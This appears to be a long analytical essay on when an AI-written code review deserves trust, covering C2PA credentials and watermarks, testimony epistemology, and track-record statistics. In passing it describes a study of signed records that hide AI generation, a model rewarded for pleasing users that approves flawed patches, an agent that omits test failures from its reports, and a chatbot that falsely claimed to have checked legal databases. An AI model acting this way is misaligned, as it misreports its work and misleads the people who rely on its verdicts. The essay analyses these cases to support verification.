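Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 pictures with an AI model and watermarked them as AI-made. They then attached one of two signed records to each copy. One record listed AI generation, and the other listed only an edit. A public checking site, Content Credentials Verify, showed copies with the first record as AI-generated and copies with the second as human-edited. Both records were cryptographically valid, because the standard doesn't require signers to disclose AI generation.

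Nemecek and colleagues describe the second record as asserting human authorship, which slightly overstates it. A person can truthfully record an edit without mentioning where the picture came from. The record and the watermark are then both accurate, but the viewer wrongly takes the lack of any mention of AI as a denial, a mistake the checking site makes very easy.

Their remedy is to run both checks together and flag any picture that has an AI watermark and a valid record with no mention of AI. They tested this on seven versions of the 500 pictures, 3,500 images in all:

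- no watermark and no record
- a watermark but no record
- a watermark and a record that disclosed AI
- a watermark and a record that mentioned only an edit
- three more versions of the last kind, with compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot before signing

The joint check classified every image correctly. Even after cropping, the worst-affected picture kept 90.2% of its watermark bits, far above the 75% threshold.

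I would not read much into the perfect score.

The researchers made every picture, chose the watermark and knew which bits to expect, so the test mostly measured how well one strong watermark survives mild handling. The 3,500 images are also versions of the same 500 pictures, so they are not 3,500 independent trials. When a check makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), or 0.6% for 500 pictures.

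The test included no genuine photographs, so it doesn't measure how often the joint check would wrongly flag one. It also included no pictures with a valid record and no watermark. Such pictures include both ordinary signed photographs and AI pictures from generators that add no watermark, and the joint check can't tell them apart. Nemecek and colleagues acknowledge that this failure is arguably more dangerous than the one they set out to detect.

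They also signed the records with a certificate they had issued themselves. The checking site warned that it didn't recognise the issuer, so in C2PA's terms the records were Valid but not Trusted. A certificate from a listed authority would probably have removed the warning, but they didn't test one.

### Showing the public only the strongest results

Young and colleagues propose keeping most doubtful results from the public. For media that a company generates and signs on secure servers, they listed 60 possible combinations of results from the record, the watermark and the fingerprint. Only 20 justified high confidence. In these, either the attached record validates and its hash matches the file, or a watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches. Both cases depend on an exact hash match, and the watermark only helps to find a record that has gone missing.

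They recommend that makers of public tools consider displaying only these results, and that companies give forensic investigators access to the weaker ones. They worry most about what they call reversal attacks, which make genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine. For instance, if someone made a trivial AI edit to a real news photograph, a tool that reads only the watermark would label the whole photograph as AI-modified, while one that reads the full record could show the original and mark the small area that changed.

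Relying on credentials disadvantages genuine material that lacks them. A witness who films an abuse on an old phone has none to show, and the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that some creators don't want to be identifiable. Young and colleagues expect that as credentials spread, people may grow sceptical of anything without them. They suggest that tools might then also need to show when they cannot establish where something came from.

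For now, such scepticism would be a mistake. *C2PA content credentials*, from the news media standards body IPTC, reports a mid-2026 survey that found C2PA records on 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%). When almost no pictures, genuine or fake, have a record, a viewer can infer almost nothing from a missing one. The maintainer could infer much more from a missing signature if the agent's provider signed every review, because an unsigned review would then be unusual.

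Weak signals are also more useful to the maintainer than to the public. A maintainer who sees an unexplained mismatch can hold the patch and ask the operator about it, while someone scrolling past a picture will probably take its label at face value.

### If the signatures themselves become forgeable

All these conclusions assume that nobody can produce a signature without the private key. On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

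Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, declined to name the affected algorithms, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

The NSA also told operators to look for certain methods in their systems. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) quotes the list, which includes EdDSA signatures and elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. C2PA's version 2.3 allows two methods that the list covers, Ed25519 and signatures on the P-256 curve. It doesn't yet allow any post-quantum signature.

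Experts disagree about what the list implies. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which include both of those methods, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident. Earlier NSA guidance had already specified P-384, so the NSA would probably have made the same choice without any new attack. Garrett adds that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one out doesn't mean it is insecure. Hurst and Garrett seem right that the list is weak evidence about any particular curve. The evidence that some method in use has a problem comes from the officials' direct statements.

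Whitehouse doesn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. If a patch from a stranger has a false record, a stolen key or a careless signer is still a much more likely explanation than a broken signature method.

Records that people need to trust for years are more exposed. Once someone can forge a signature, they can also sign a new record and give it an old date. A genuine old record can then be trusted only if independent evidence shows that it existed before the signature method failed. Timestamps should provide that evidence, so the UMBC team's finding that they can be replaced is more serious for these records. Replacement signature methods already exist, and *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US standards agency NIST is approaching the switch.

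The table assumes that the cryptography is sound.

| Result of the check | What it licenses believing | What it does not license believing |
|---|---|---|
| The record is Trusted, the hash matches, and a separate check finds no revocation | The named signer made these statements about the covered bytes, and nobody without the key has changed either | The statements are true, the output is correct, or the date and uncovered parts are original |
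| The record is Valid, but the signer is not on the list | Someone with the use of this key made these statements | The signer is who the certificate names |
| Validation fails | Something is wrong with the file, record, certificate or validator | Someone tampered with the file |
| Two validators disagree | They use different rules or lists, or one has made an error | The more convenient verdict is the right one |
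| There is no record | Very little, unless this source signs everything | The file is a forgery |
| The decoder finds an AI watermark | Something able to write this mark processed the picture or an earlier version | AI made the whole picture, or nobody has changed it since |
| The decoder finds no watermark | Very little | A person made the picture |
| A watermark leads to a stored record that validates and whose hash matches | The same as if the record were attached | The same further claims that an attached record leaves open |
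| The soft fingerprint matches | The file resembles one in the database | It is the same file |
| There is an AI watermark and a valid record that doesn't mention AI | The record may leave out part of the file's history, or someone may have added the mark | The signer lied |

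## Choosing a default: must trust in an AI author be earned?

Suppose the checks on the review establish which dated version of which model wrote it, and that nobody has altered it since. But the version came out last week, and the maintainer has never used it and has no evidence about how good it is. May the maintainer believe the review's conclusion that the patch introduces no security flaw, or does the maintainer first need evidence that the model is reliable?

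Philosophers have long disagreed about whether trust in human speakers must be earned. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, while anti-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe by default and needs a reason only to refuse. The difference rarely matters with an old acquaintance, because the hearer already has plenty of reasons. It matters with strangers, and also with each new model version, since users don't yet fully know how reliable it is.

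### Reductionism: belief needs reasons

Reductionism goes back at least to Hume. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets it out, a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if and only if

- the hearer has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and these do not ultimately rest on testimony themselves, and
- the hearer has no undefeated defeater, meaning no unanswered reason to think the testimony false or unlikely to be true.

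The ban on reasons that rest on testimony is hard to meet when the author is an AI system. A developer's published test scores are themselves testimony, so a maintainer who believes the review because of those scores still needs some other reason to believe the developer.

Global reductionists think the hearer needs evidence that testimony in general is reliable. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody could collect that evidence. To confirm what Alice says, I may need Bill's word, and to confirm what Bill says, I may need Carly's, so I either go in a circle or never finish. Nobody has time to personally check enough of history, medicine and biology, either. A maintainer who has a second model confirm the first model's reviews, and a third confirm the second's, has the same problem. Testing the patch against a malicious upload would avoid it.

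A further objection is that testimony is too varied to have one level of reliability. People are very reliable about which music they like and much less so about politics. The reliability of AI output also varies with the kind of claim.

Fricker defends a local form of reductionism, on which a hearer needs evidence only that this speaker is trustworthy about this utterance. She agrees that global reductionism looks hopeless, since children acquire language and a picture of the world by simply trusting people, but she thinks nobody needs it to succeed. You can check a friend's claim to have a new puppy by going to see it. After a few such visits, you have evidence, independent of anyone's testimony, that the friend is trustworthy about pets.

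Her target is an argument for default trust that runs roughly like this:

1. People often gain knowledge from testimony.
2. A hearer generally can't confirm independently that a speaker is trustworthy.
3. So people can gain knowledge from testimony only if they have a right to trust speakers without confirmation.
4. So they have that right.

Fricker accepts the first premise and rejects the second. She thinks the second is appealing because people confuse the local question with the global one. She calls the supposed right "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Anyone who had it could fully justify a belief by saying "someone told me so", without ever considering what the speaker was like.

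Her reply is even stronger for models than for people. The maintainer can test a fixed model version on the same flawed patch two hundred times, starting fresh each time, which is easy and fairly cheap but impossible with a human colleague. So if the case for default trust depends on how hard it is to confirm that a speaker is trustworthy, that case is weak for AI authors.

Local reductionism has problems too. A three-year-old hasn't lived long enough to have good reasons for thinking her parents reliable, yet she surely learns from what they tell her. Fricker later answered this by requiring reasons of adults but not of young children. An AI overseer that starts each session with no memory of the last also hasn't seen any outcomes itself, but it shouldn't get the same exemption, because its operator can give it a log of them.

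If you ask a passer-by for directions in a new country and she tells you that your hotel is three blocks down the road, believing her seems fine, although you know next to nothing about her. Tim Kenyon has replied on behalf of local reductionists that a hearer can draw on the context even when the speaker is unknown. You might reason, for instance, that she has nothing to gain by misleading you. The context of the upload patch is less reassuring, because its contributor may have a great deal to gain and a flaw in the code could go unnoticed for years.

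### Anti-reductionism: belief until there is a reason to stop

Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer doesn't need positive reasons to be justified in believing what a speaker says, as long as the hearer has no undefeated defeater. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, held an early version of this view, and Coady defended a modern one. Under Tyler Burge's version, which he calls the Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept any intelligible proposition that someone presents as true unless there are stronger reasons not to. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, illustrates it with a claim most people would just believe, a stranger's remark that she grew up in Spokane and that the weather there is nothing like Seattle's.

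Some anti-reductionists, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, add that the hearer must watch for defeaters, so that not noticing any is some indication that there are none.

The standard objection to anti-reductionism is that it permits gullibility. Fricker's example is an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. A reader may have no particular reason to doubt the post, but believing it on that basis seems careless. An anti-reductionist could answer that everybody knows anonymous blogs are unreliable, and that this knowledge is a defeater.

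That answer doesn't help with Jennifer Lackey's example. You see some aliens drop a notebook, which seems to say in English that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no evidence that aliens are unreliable, because you have no evidence about aliens at all. The notebook might be a diary or a novel, and for all you know the words only look like English. Believing the report would be irrational, and the obvious explanation is that you have no positive reasons to trust it.

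A new model is less mysterious than the aliens, since people built it and have studied others like it. But the example shows that intelligible sentences and a lack of counterevidence aren't enough to justify trust when the hearer knows nothing about how the author produces what it writes.

Lackey defends a hybrid view in which justification depends on both the hearer and the speaker. The hearer needs some reasons that don't rest on testimony, but they only have to be good enough that relying on the speaker isn't irrational. The speaker also has to be reliable in fact. The hearer's reasons can be weaker than a reductionist would demand because the speaker's reliability provides part of the justification.

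On Lackey's view, a careful maintainer can lack justification without having made any mistake. Some of the resellers that Zhang and colleagues tested sold a small model under the name "GPT-5". A maintainer who had good experience of GPT-5 and unknowingly bought reviews from such a reseller would have done their part, but the system that wrote the reviews might not be reliable. An overseer would find the theory hard to use as a rule, because nobody can follow "believe it if the author is in fact reliable" without first finding out whether the author is reliable. But the theory does explain why checking the author's identity is worthwhile.

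### Whether watching the speaker helps

Fricker expects hearers to monitor speakers for signs that they are insincere or incompetent. Kourken Michaelian has used research on lie detection to argue that monitoring does little good. People are bad at distinguishing lies from honest statements, so a hearer who monitors is about as reliable as one who trusts blindly. If so, requiring hearers to monitor would leave them with far fewer justified beliefs than they think they have.

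For example, suppose 90 of 100 statements are honest and true, the other 10 are lies, and a listener judges each kind correctly 60% of the time. The listener accepts 54 of the true statements and 4 of the lies, so about 93% of the resulting beliefs are true. Someone who believed all 100 statements would be right 90% of the time. Monitoring raises the share of true beliefs by about three percentage points, but the listener rejects 36 true statements.

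The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Dan Sperber and Paul Harris among those who have argued on empirical grounds that people monitor better than this. Michaelian's conclusion is also milder than it first sounds, because people discover lies by different methods outside the laboratory than inside it. Blind trust does well in the example only because nine in ten statements were honest. If half had been lies, the blind truster would have been right half the time and the monitor 60% of the time.

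The maintainer therefore has reason to stop judging honesty by the prose. People acquired whatever slight skill they have at reading one another from faces, voices and human writing, and there is little reason to expect it to work on a model. Michaelian's argument doesn't apply to comparing the review with the log of files the agent opened.

### Whether the arguments for default trust extend to a model

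Reid thought that God or nature had given human beings a disposition to tell the truth, a disposition to believe what they are told, and some sense of when not to trust a speaker. The hearer brings the last two to any conversation, including one with a machine. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues argue in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that a chatbot's fluent conversation and use of "I" can lead people to treat it as something like a person and to trust it more than they should.

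The disposition to tell the truth has to come from the speaker. Developers train models to answer accurately, and a well-trained model may have a disposition that serves the same purpose as the human one. But people share a common nature, so knowing some of them tells you something about the rest, whereas models differ in how they were trained, and someone could deliberately train a deceptive one. Reid's argument therefore supports, at best, default trust in models whose training went well. Anyone who knows that a particular model is one of them already has the positive reasons a reductionist asks for.

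One might hope that models inherit reliability from the human testimony they learn from. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) allows them a more modest inheritance. A model takes over the products of people's practice of telling one another things, without taking over the standing of someone who tells. The paper predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of the practice more consistently than it preserves who said something, where it came from, or what later cast doubt on it. If that is right, a model could pick up the manner of a careful security review and still repeat advice that its source had withdrawn. (This is a prediction, and the maintainer's model may do better, especially if it can look things up.)

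Burge's argument doesn't depend on human nature in the same way. It starts from the claim that an intelligible assertion is, on the face of it, a sign of a rational source, because Burge thinks sentences with content presuppose a system that deals with the world and uses reasons. It then moves from the source's rationality to the truth of what the source asserts. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) finds two default entitlements in Burge's account, one to rely on one's own understanding of the words and one to rely on the rationality of their source.

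There is little doubt that the maintainer understands the words of an AI review, but it is less clear what their rational source might be. The people who wrote the training text never saw this patch. The case for the agent is stronger than it was a few years ago, since an agent that opens files, runs tests and changes its verdict when a test fails seems to be doing something much like using reasons.

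Even then, the second step faces what Batoon, in *Unified Agency, Rational Lies, and the Murderers at the Door*, calls the rational deception objection, which is that lying is sometimes rational. Batoon develops a Kantian reply on which lying is never rational, but it would be a lot to assume that this holds for a model. If training rewarded a model for verdicts that users liked, the model could be very good at pursuing that reward, and so rational in one ordinary sense, while approving patches it should have rejected.

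Burge did extend his view to some computers. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which says that four colours suffice for any flat map, with a program that worked through far too many cases for a person to check. Burge argued that their readers could accept the program's output by default. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey agree, because the program only automated steps that mathematicians understood and could have taken themselves. They argue that this isn't true of a language model, whose workings are opaque. They propose having the model write out a proof and running a transparent checker on it. This works for a theorem but, like Gabbay's certificates, not for a claim as open-ended as "introduces no security flaw".

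According to Graham's *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (2018), by 2011 Burge had given up the claim that belief in testimony can have a purely non-empirical warrant. He kept the default entitlement and the claim that testimony is reliable in normal conditions.

According to Graham, a hearer's entitlement depends on the hearer's own capacity to understand and accept speech, not on whether the speaker is reliable today. That capacity has to be working properly and has to lead reliably to true beliefs in "normal conditions", roughly the conditions in which it formed. A hearer outside those conditions, for instance one who meets a habitual liar, keeps the entitlement until there is reason to suspect that conditions aren't normal.

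People's capacity to understand speech evolved among people, and nearly everyone alive today learned to talk from people. This seems to imply that a maintainer who takes the review for a colleague's work is entitled to believe it by default, but loses that entitlement on learning that a model wrote it. A signature proving AI authorship would then remove a ground for belief. The maintainer would need to find other reasons to believe the review, though the signature wouldn't be evidence that it is wrong.

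Fricker's theory has a similar gap. She lets hearers take a good deal about ordinary speakers for granted, but only because everyone knows a lot about people. A person who writes a detailed account of a function has almost certainly read it, because making one up would be more work. Someone who finds a hard bug can be expected to notice an easy one. Neither inference is safe with a model, which can easily invent detail and may find a hard bug while missing an easy one. Overseers can replace this common knowledge with knowledge about models, but they have to acquire it and keep it up to date.

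### Whether an AI system can testify

Many philosophers would say that none of these theories applies, because a model's output isn't testimony. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces their view to the assumptions that a testifier must intend to convey something, be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and be capable of being trusted, which on this view means being able to betray someone and not merely to fail.

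On similar grounds, *AI assertion* holds that something can make assertions only if its outputs function to describe things and the agents it deals with can impose sanctions on it. Sparrow et al. draw on Robert Brandom's idea that asserting is an action, so only a moral agent can do it. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024) argue in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA* that testimony is a human institution that works because liars lose their reputations. A driver, by contrast, relies on a speedometer but doesn't feel let down by it when it is wrong.

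Álvarez and Espinosa also revive an argument that Bernard Williams made in 1973. A person can say the opposite of what they believe without anything being wrong with their mind. Williams thought that a mismatch between a machine's output and its inner state would be a breakdown, so machines couldn't be insincere. But suppose training has rewarded an agent for leaving test failures out of its reports. The omission would happen regularly and serve a purpose, and the system would be doing what its training had shaped it to do. The maintainer has to guard against this much as they would against insincerity, whether or not it counts as insincerity.

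Magnus is more sceptical, arguing in *On trusting chatbots* that chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense, so they can have neither knowledge nor sincerity and can't be authorities on anything. In Magnus's view, they have a model of how people talk but nothing that connects the talk to the world. Magnus recalls the lawyers who were fined in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One had asked whether the cases were real, and the chatbot replied that it had double-checked the legal databases, which it could not consult.

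Part of this is out of date, because the agent reviewing the patch can open the file and run the program, and a log can show whether it did. But Magnus also points out that a chatbot's rate of true statements varies with the topic, the wording of the question and the provider's latest changes, which is still a good reason to distrust any single accuracy figure.

Even if the sceptics are right that the review isn't testimony, the maintainer may still be entitled to believe it. Freiman quotes Fricker's example of recorded announcements at railway stations, which Fricker classes as fake testimony. A passenger who finds out that a machine produced the announcement still has as good a basis for believing it as before, presumably because a railway company runs the system and has good reason to keep it accurate.

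Freiman proposes a new category, "AI-testimony", for outputs that state a proposition, reach the hearer with no other human directly involved, and seem to the hearer like something a person might say. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that revising concepts this way does little to answer people's questions, such as when to rely on an output. Bell agrees that AI systems aren't literally testifiers, but recommends treating them as if they were, in the way a scientist uses a model. This means drawing a conclusion about human testifiers, then asking whether it depends on features that the AI system shares.

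This works quite well for the patch. Like a human reviewer, the agent can miss something in a file it never opened, so it still makes sense to ask what it read. A human reviewer may also be careful for fear of being blamed for a breach. We can't trust the agent for that reason unless its operator can be blamed instead.

One can also treat the output as an instrument reading. Heersmink and colleagues group beliefs formed from a chatbot's answers with those formed by reading a thermometer, though they note that a chatbot, unlike a thermometer, can take follow-up questions. People trust thermometers without checking them because others have made and tested a great many. So this view leads back to something close to local reductionism, except that trust depends on evidence of the instrument's calibration rather than the speaker's character.

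A thermometer, though, measures only one quantity, so checking it against ice and boiling water shows how far to trust the readings in between. A model answers questions about anything, and its mistakes, such as missing a length check, don't fall along a single scale. An agent that has done well on memory errors may be poor at spotting a weak password rule, so the maintainer has to test it on each kind of flaw that matters.

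Ted Mark, in a talk abstract published by UC Irvine (2026), suggests a third possibility, that a model gives indirect reports of what some authority would say. Among other conditions, the authority must really be one on the subject and must have asserted the claim, and the model must report it reliably. This account fits a question about the guarantees in a library's documentation. It doesn't fit the verdict on the patch, because the code is new and no expert has commented on it.

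### Reports about inner states

An agent might add to its code review that it is unsure about the upload handler, or that it enjoyed working on the code. Many people would use the first remark and dismiss the second. Gerol Petruzella argues in *The Inconsistency Critique* that this practice has no principled basis. People usually dismiss such remarks on the grounds that the model learned them from human writing, but it learned most of the history and security advice it gives the same way. The same people often accept a model's denial that it has feelings, though training shapes denials as much as claims. Šekrst attributes the stock denial of consciousness to a small set of curated dialogues, which supports Petruzella's point about denials.

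The most serious reply is that a model's factual statements come, through its training text, from people who had evidence for them, while text about human feelings can teach a model how to describe feelings but not whether it has any. Petruzella answers that nobody traces statements back to their sources this way in practice, and that people trust models on facts because they can check the answers. Human reports of pain aren't independently checked either, yet people believe them.

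A critic can then appeal to biology by arguing that each of us knows we are conscious and that other people are built like us. Petruzella grants that this has force, but asks which biological features matter and whether something without a body could have their equivalents.

Being able to check does seem to justify most of the difference. The maintainer can see whether flaws turned up more often in the functions an agent said it was unsure about than elsewhere, but there is no similar way to find out whether it enjoyed the code. That is a reason to suspend judgement on the remark, not to reject it, and the same applies if the agent denies enjoying anything. Petruzella asks for little more than equal scrutiny of claims and denials, and doesn't argue that either deserves much confidence.

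### What the maintainer may believe

Suppose the maintainer has already compared dozens of this version's reviews of similar patches with the results of independent testing, the reviews proved accurate, and nothing about today's review looks suspicious. A reductionist has the reasons she requires to trust it, an anti-reductionist has no defeater, and someone who regards the agent as an instrument has calibrated it. Lackey would agree that the maintainer can trust the review, provided the model really is reliable. Only Sparrow et al. would not yet agree, because they would still want to know which person or company answers for the verdict.

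If the log shows that the agent never opened the changed file, nobody in the debate would say the maintainer is justified in believing the review on the agent's word.

They disagree about last week's release. Someone who reads Burge's Acceptance Principle as covering any intelligible statement would let the maintainer believe the review straight away, but someone who thinks default trust depends on human nature, or on the conditions in which people learn to talk, would not. Fricker would ask for evidence about this model on this kind of claim. On Lackey's view, some modest reasons might be enough, such as good results from the previous version, but only if the new version is in fact as good.

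This disagreement affects the patch in a fairly narrow range of cases. If the contributor is a stranger who arranged the review, even an anti-reductionist has a reason for doubt, because the contributor could have run ten reviews and forwarded the most favorable. The theories lead to different decisions when the maintainer's own project runs the new version on its own machines and nothing seems wrong. An anti-reductionist would then rely on the model until it caused problems, while a reductionist would first test it on old patches whose flaws are known.

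For a security verdict, the reductionist's policy looks better. The main complaint against reductionism is that it requires more evidence than ordinary people can get, but this maintainer could get a useful amount in an afternoon. Waiting for problems to appear is also a poor way to learn about a reviewer, because its mistakes may stay hidden until somebody exploits them. Until the maintainer has that evidence, they can still treat the report as a list of places to look.

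## Using a track record

For last week's release, the maintainer lacks a track record, which is a set of the author's past outputs that somebody has checked independently. This is where knowing the author helps most. An anonymous report gives the maintainer only its text to go on. If the report verifiably comes from a particular dated version, the maintainer can connect it with that version's earlier reports and with how those turned out. (A provider that changes the model without changing its name breaks the connection.)

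Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a passer-by who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition that you understand but have never considered. Whether you should believe it depends partly on whether the speaker is a mathematics professor you know or a nine-year-old child.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman asks how a novice could reasonably trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other. He lists five possible sources of evidence:

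- the arguments each expert gives
- whether other experts agree
- what people who assess experts think of them, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past track records

A novice often can't judge the arguments, because only an expert could check many of the premises. The novice might still notice that one expert rebuts every point the other makes and is never rebutted in return, which Goldman counts as some evidence of greater expertise. Goldman is more wary of quick, smooth answers, since a well-coached witness can give those too. A language model can also answer quickly and smoothly whether or not it is right.

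Agreement adds little if the people who agree depend on one another. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so you learn nothing new by counting them. Running the same model ten times on the upload patch is similar, because the model has the same blind spots each time.

An AI system's nearest equivalent to a credential is its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Benchmarks vary in quality. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI reviewed eight more benchmarks in October. It graded one as verified and three as flawed, and couldn't find enough information to judge the other four.

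On interests, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This is a reason for caution about test results that a model's own developer chose to publish.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, but a novice would seem to need expertise to judge whether an expert's answers were right. Goldman replies that a question can be hard at one time and easy at another. In 2001, only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check by looking up. A novice who sees someone repeatedly get such questions right can infer that this person has some special knowledge, without knowing what it is.

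Part of his argument is that lucky guesses are unlikely when a question has many possible answers. A doctor who picks an effective drug from tens of thousands probably didn't guess. Similarly, in code review, if the agent names a line of code and an input that will crash the program, and the program then crashes on that input, the agent probably didn't guess. But "introduces no security flaw" is a yes-or-no verdict, and a reviewer that approved everything would be right about every clean patch.

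### Whether it takes an expert to read the record

Huang's *Track Records* describes two standard difficulties with judging experts this way. Laypeople rarely have access to what an expert has said, and when they do, they often can't tell whether it was correct. A record can also mislead because it depends on which tasks were attempted. A top scientist who takes only the hardest questions may have a worse record than a mediocre colleague. Similarly, if the maintainer sends the most difficult patches to the best model, that model may end up with the most mistakes.

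Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that properly applying any of Goldman's criteria requires expertise the novice lacks. If your new brake pads work, you have evidence that your mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. You could compare how often other mechanics recommend new pads, but their customers may drive differently. To find out, you would need to randomly assign many drivers to mechanics. Levy concludes that people instead use these criteria to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. This works well only if they trusted the right sources to begin with.

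The patch is like the brake pads. The maintainer can try to trigger a flaw that the agent reports, but if the agent reports no flaw, no later event settles the question the way looking up settles the eclipse. A year without an attack might mean that the patch was clean, that nobody has found the flaw yet, or that somebody found it and kept quiet.

Unlike Levy's car owner, the maintainer can test the agent by removing a length check from code they understand and seeing whether the agent notices. They already know the right answer because they planted the flaw. Levy's objection is strongest where nobody can set such a test, as in the public disputes he has in mind, where the experts don't even agree on what counts as success. It would also apply to a manager with no programming experience, who would have to trust whoever chose the planted flaws.

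### When everyone follows the early leaders

Huang also argues that track records can mislead a community even when they are public and scored correctly. She tests this with a computer simulation in which agents try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. The six possibilities range from never to always in steps of 20 percentage points. In each round, every agent tosses the coin once, sees only its own result, and updates its beliefs with some random error. Some agents make larger errors than others. Every agent can see how well the others have predicted tosses so far.

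In the baseline version, the agents form beliefs from their own tosses alone. In the other version, they also consider the average opinion of the agents with the best records. This made the group's beliefs less accurate on average over 600 runs of 100 steps each. The agents that others consulted most were also much less likely to be the accurate ones.

This happens because a few agents start with lucky predictions, and the others move towards their opinions before the records are long enough to distinguish skill from luck. After that, everybody predicts much the same thing, so longer records don't separate them either. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and one agent forecasts 70% and another 72%. By the scoring rule Huang uses, their average scores differ by only 0.0004, and it would take more than 8,000 tosses for that gap to reach twice its standard error.

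She tried two remedies. Accuracy improved greatly when agents waited until the 51st step before listening to anyone, but only modestly when half of them chose at random whom to consult. She also points out that a similar model by Bruner and Holman gave much more optimistic results, partly because its agents learned slowly whom to trust and saw only the results of those they had consulted.

A maintainer who tests several models that don't learn from one another is in a situation like the baseline version, where track records became a better guide to accuracy over time. The warning applies to a maintainer who picks whichever reviewer most other projects use, since those projects may all have chosen it because it did well in its first week.

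### What 300 correct outputs show

Suppose the maintainer has checked 300 outputs from this version and found no errors. Let ε be the chance that it errs on a task of this kind, and suppose that its errors are independent. The chance of a clean record is then

(1 − ε)³⁰⁰

This equals 5% when ε is about 0.99%. Any version with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 checks. So the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%, consistent with the 3/n rule that applied to the watermark test.

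The bound is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the error rate is below 1%. To get a probability like that, the maintainer has to start with some view about which error rates are likely. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n checks with no errors, the probability density for ε is (n + 1)(1 − ε)ⁿ, and its average is

1 / (n + 2)

For 300 checks, the expected error rate is therefore 1/302, or about 0.33%. With this prior, the chance that the rate is below 1% is about 95%. The prior still makes some difference after 300 checks. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1 and leads to an expected rate of 1/602.

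By this arithmetic, a record with one error is not much worse, since the upper bound rises only to about 1.6%. The kind of error may matter more. A missed length check would worry this maintainer more than a misspelt function name.

A track record is much weaker evidence when the outputs aren't independent. If the 300 reviews covered 30 patches ten times each, with small changes, the version may have passed closer to 30 separate tests, for which the upper bound is about 10%.

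The upper bound also depends on how many patches were flawed. Suppose all 300 outputs were reviews, but only 15 of the patches had a security flaw. If the version caught all 15, the upper bound on its rate of missed flaws is about 18%, not 1%, because it had only 15 chances to miss one. To bring that down to 1%, the maintainer would need about 300 flawed patches, so they have good reason to plant some. They should measure false alarms separately, on clean patches, because a reviewer that flagged every patch would never miss a flaw.

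### When the next task is of a different kind

The calculation assumes that future tasks resemble the checked ones. Suppose that 5% of future tasks are of a kind the maintainer never tested, and that the version gets 20% of those wrong. Its expected error rate becomes

0.95 × 1/302 + 0.05 × 0.20 ≈ 1.3%

About three quarters of the expected errors now come from the one task in twenty that is of the new kind. Even 3,000 clean checks on familiar tasks, instead of 300, would lower the expected error rate only to about 1.0%. But if the maintainer tried just 20 tasks of the new kind, they would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one error.

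It is hard to know where one kind of task stops and another begins. Upload handlers in two programming languages might be the same kind of task for a human reviewer but not for a model.

Recent tests suggest that a model's overall score is a poor guide to how well it will do a particular kind of work. Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's grading scheme, 17 percentage points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

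Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, suggest several reasons why a model's benchmark scores may not match its performance on real work. Benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. Epoch's tasks also require a model to gather context and use tools.

The 17-point gap shouldn't carry too much weight either. Epoch's October round used only 11 tasks. If the November round was similar in size, one or two unusual results could account for much of the gap. Some of the tasks, such as designing graphics, also have little to do with reviewing code.

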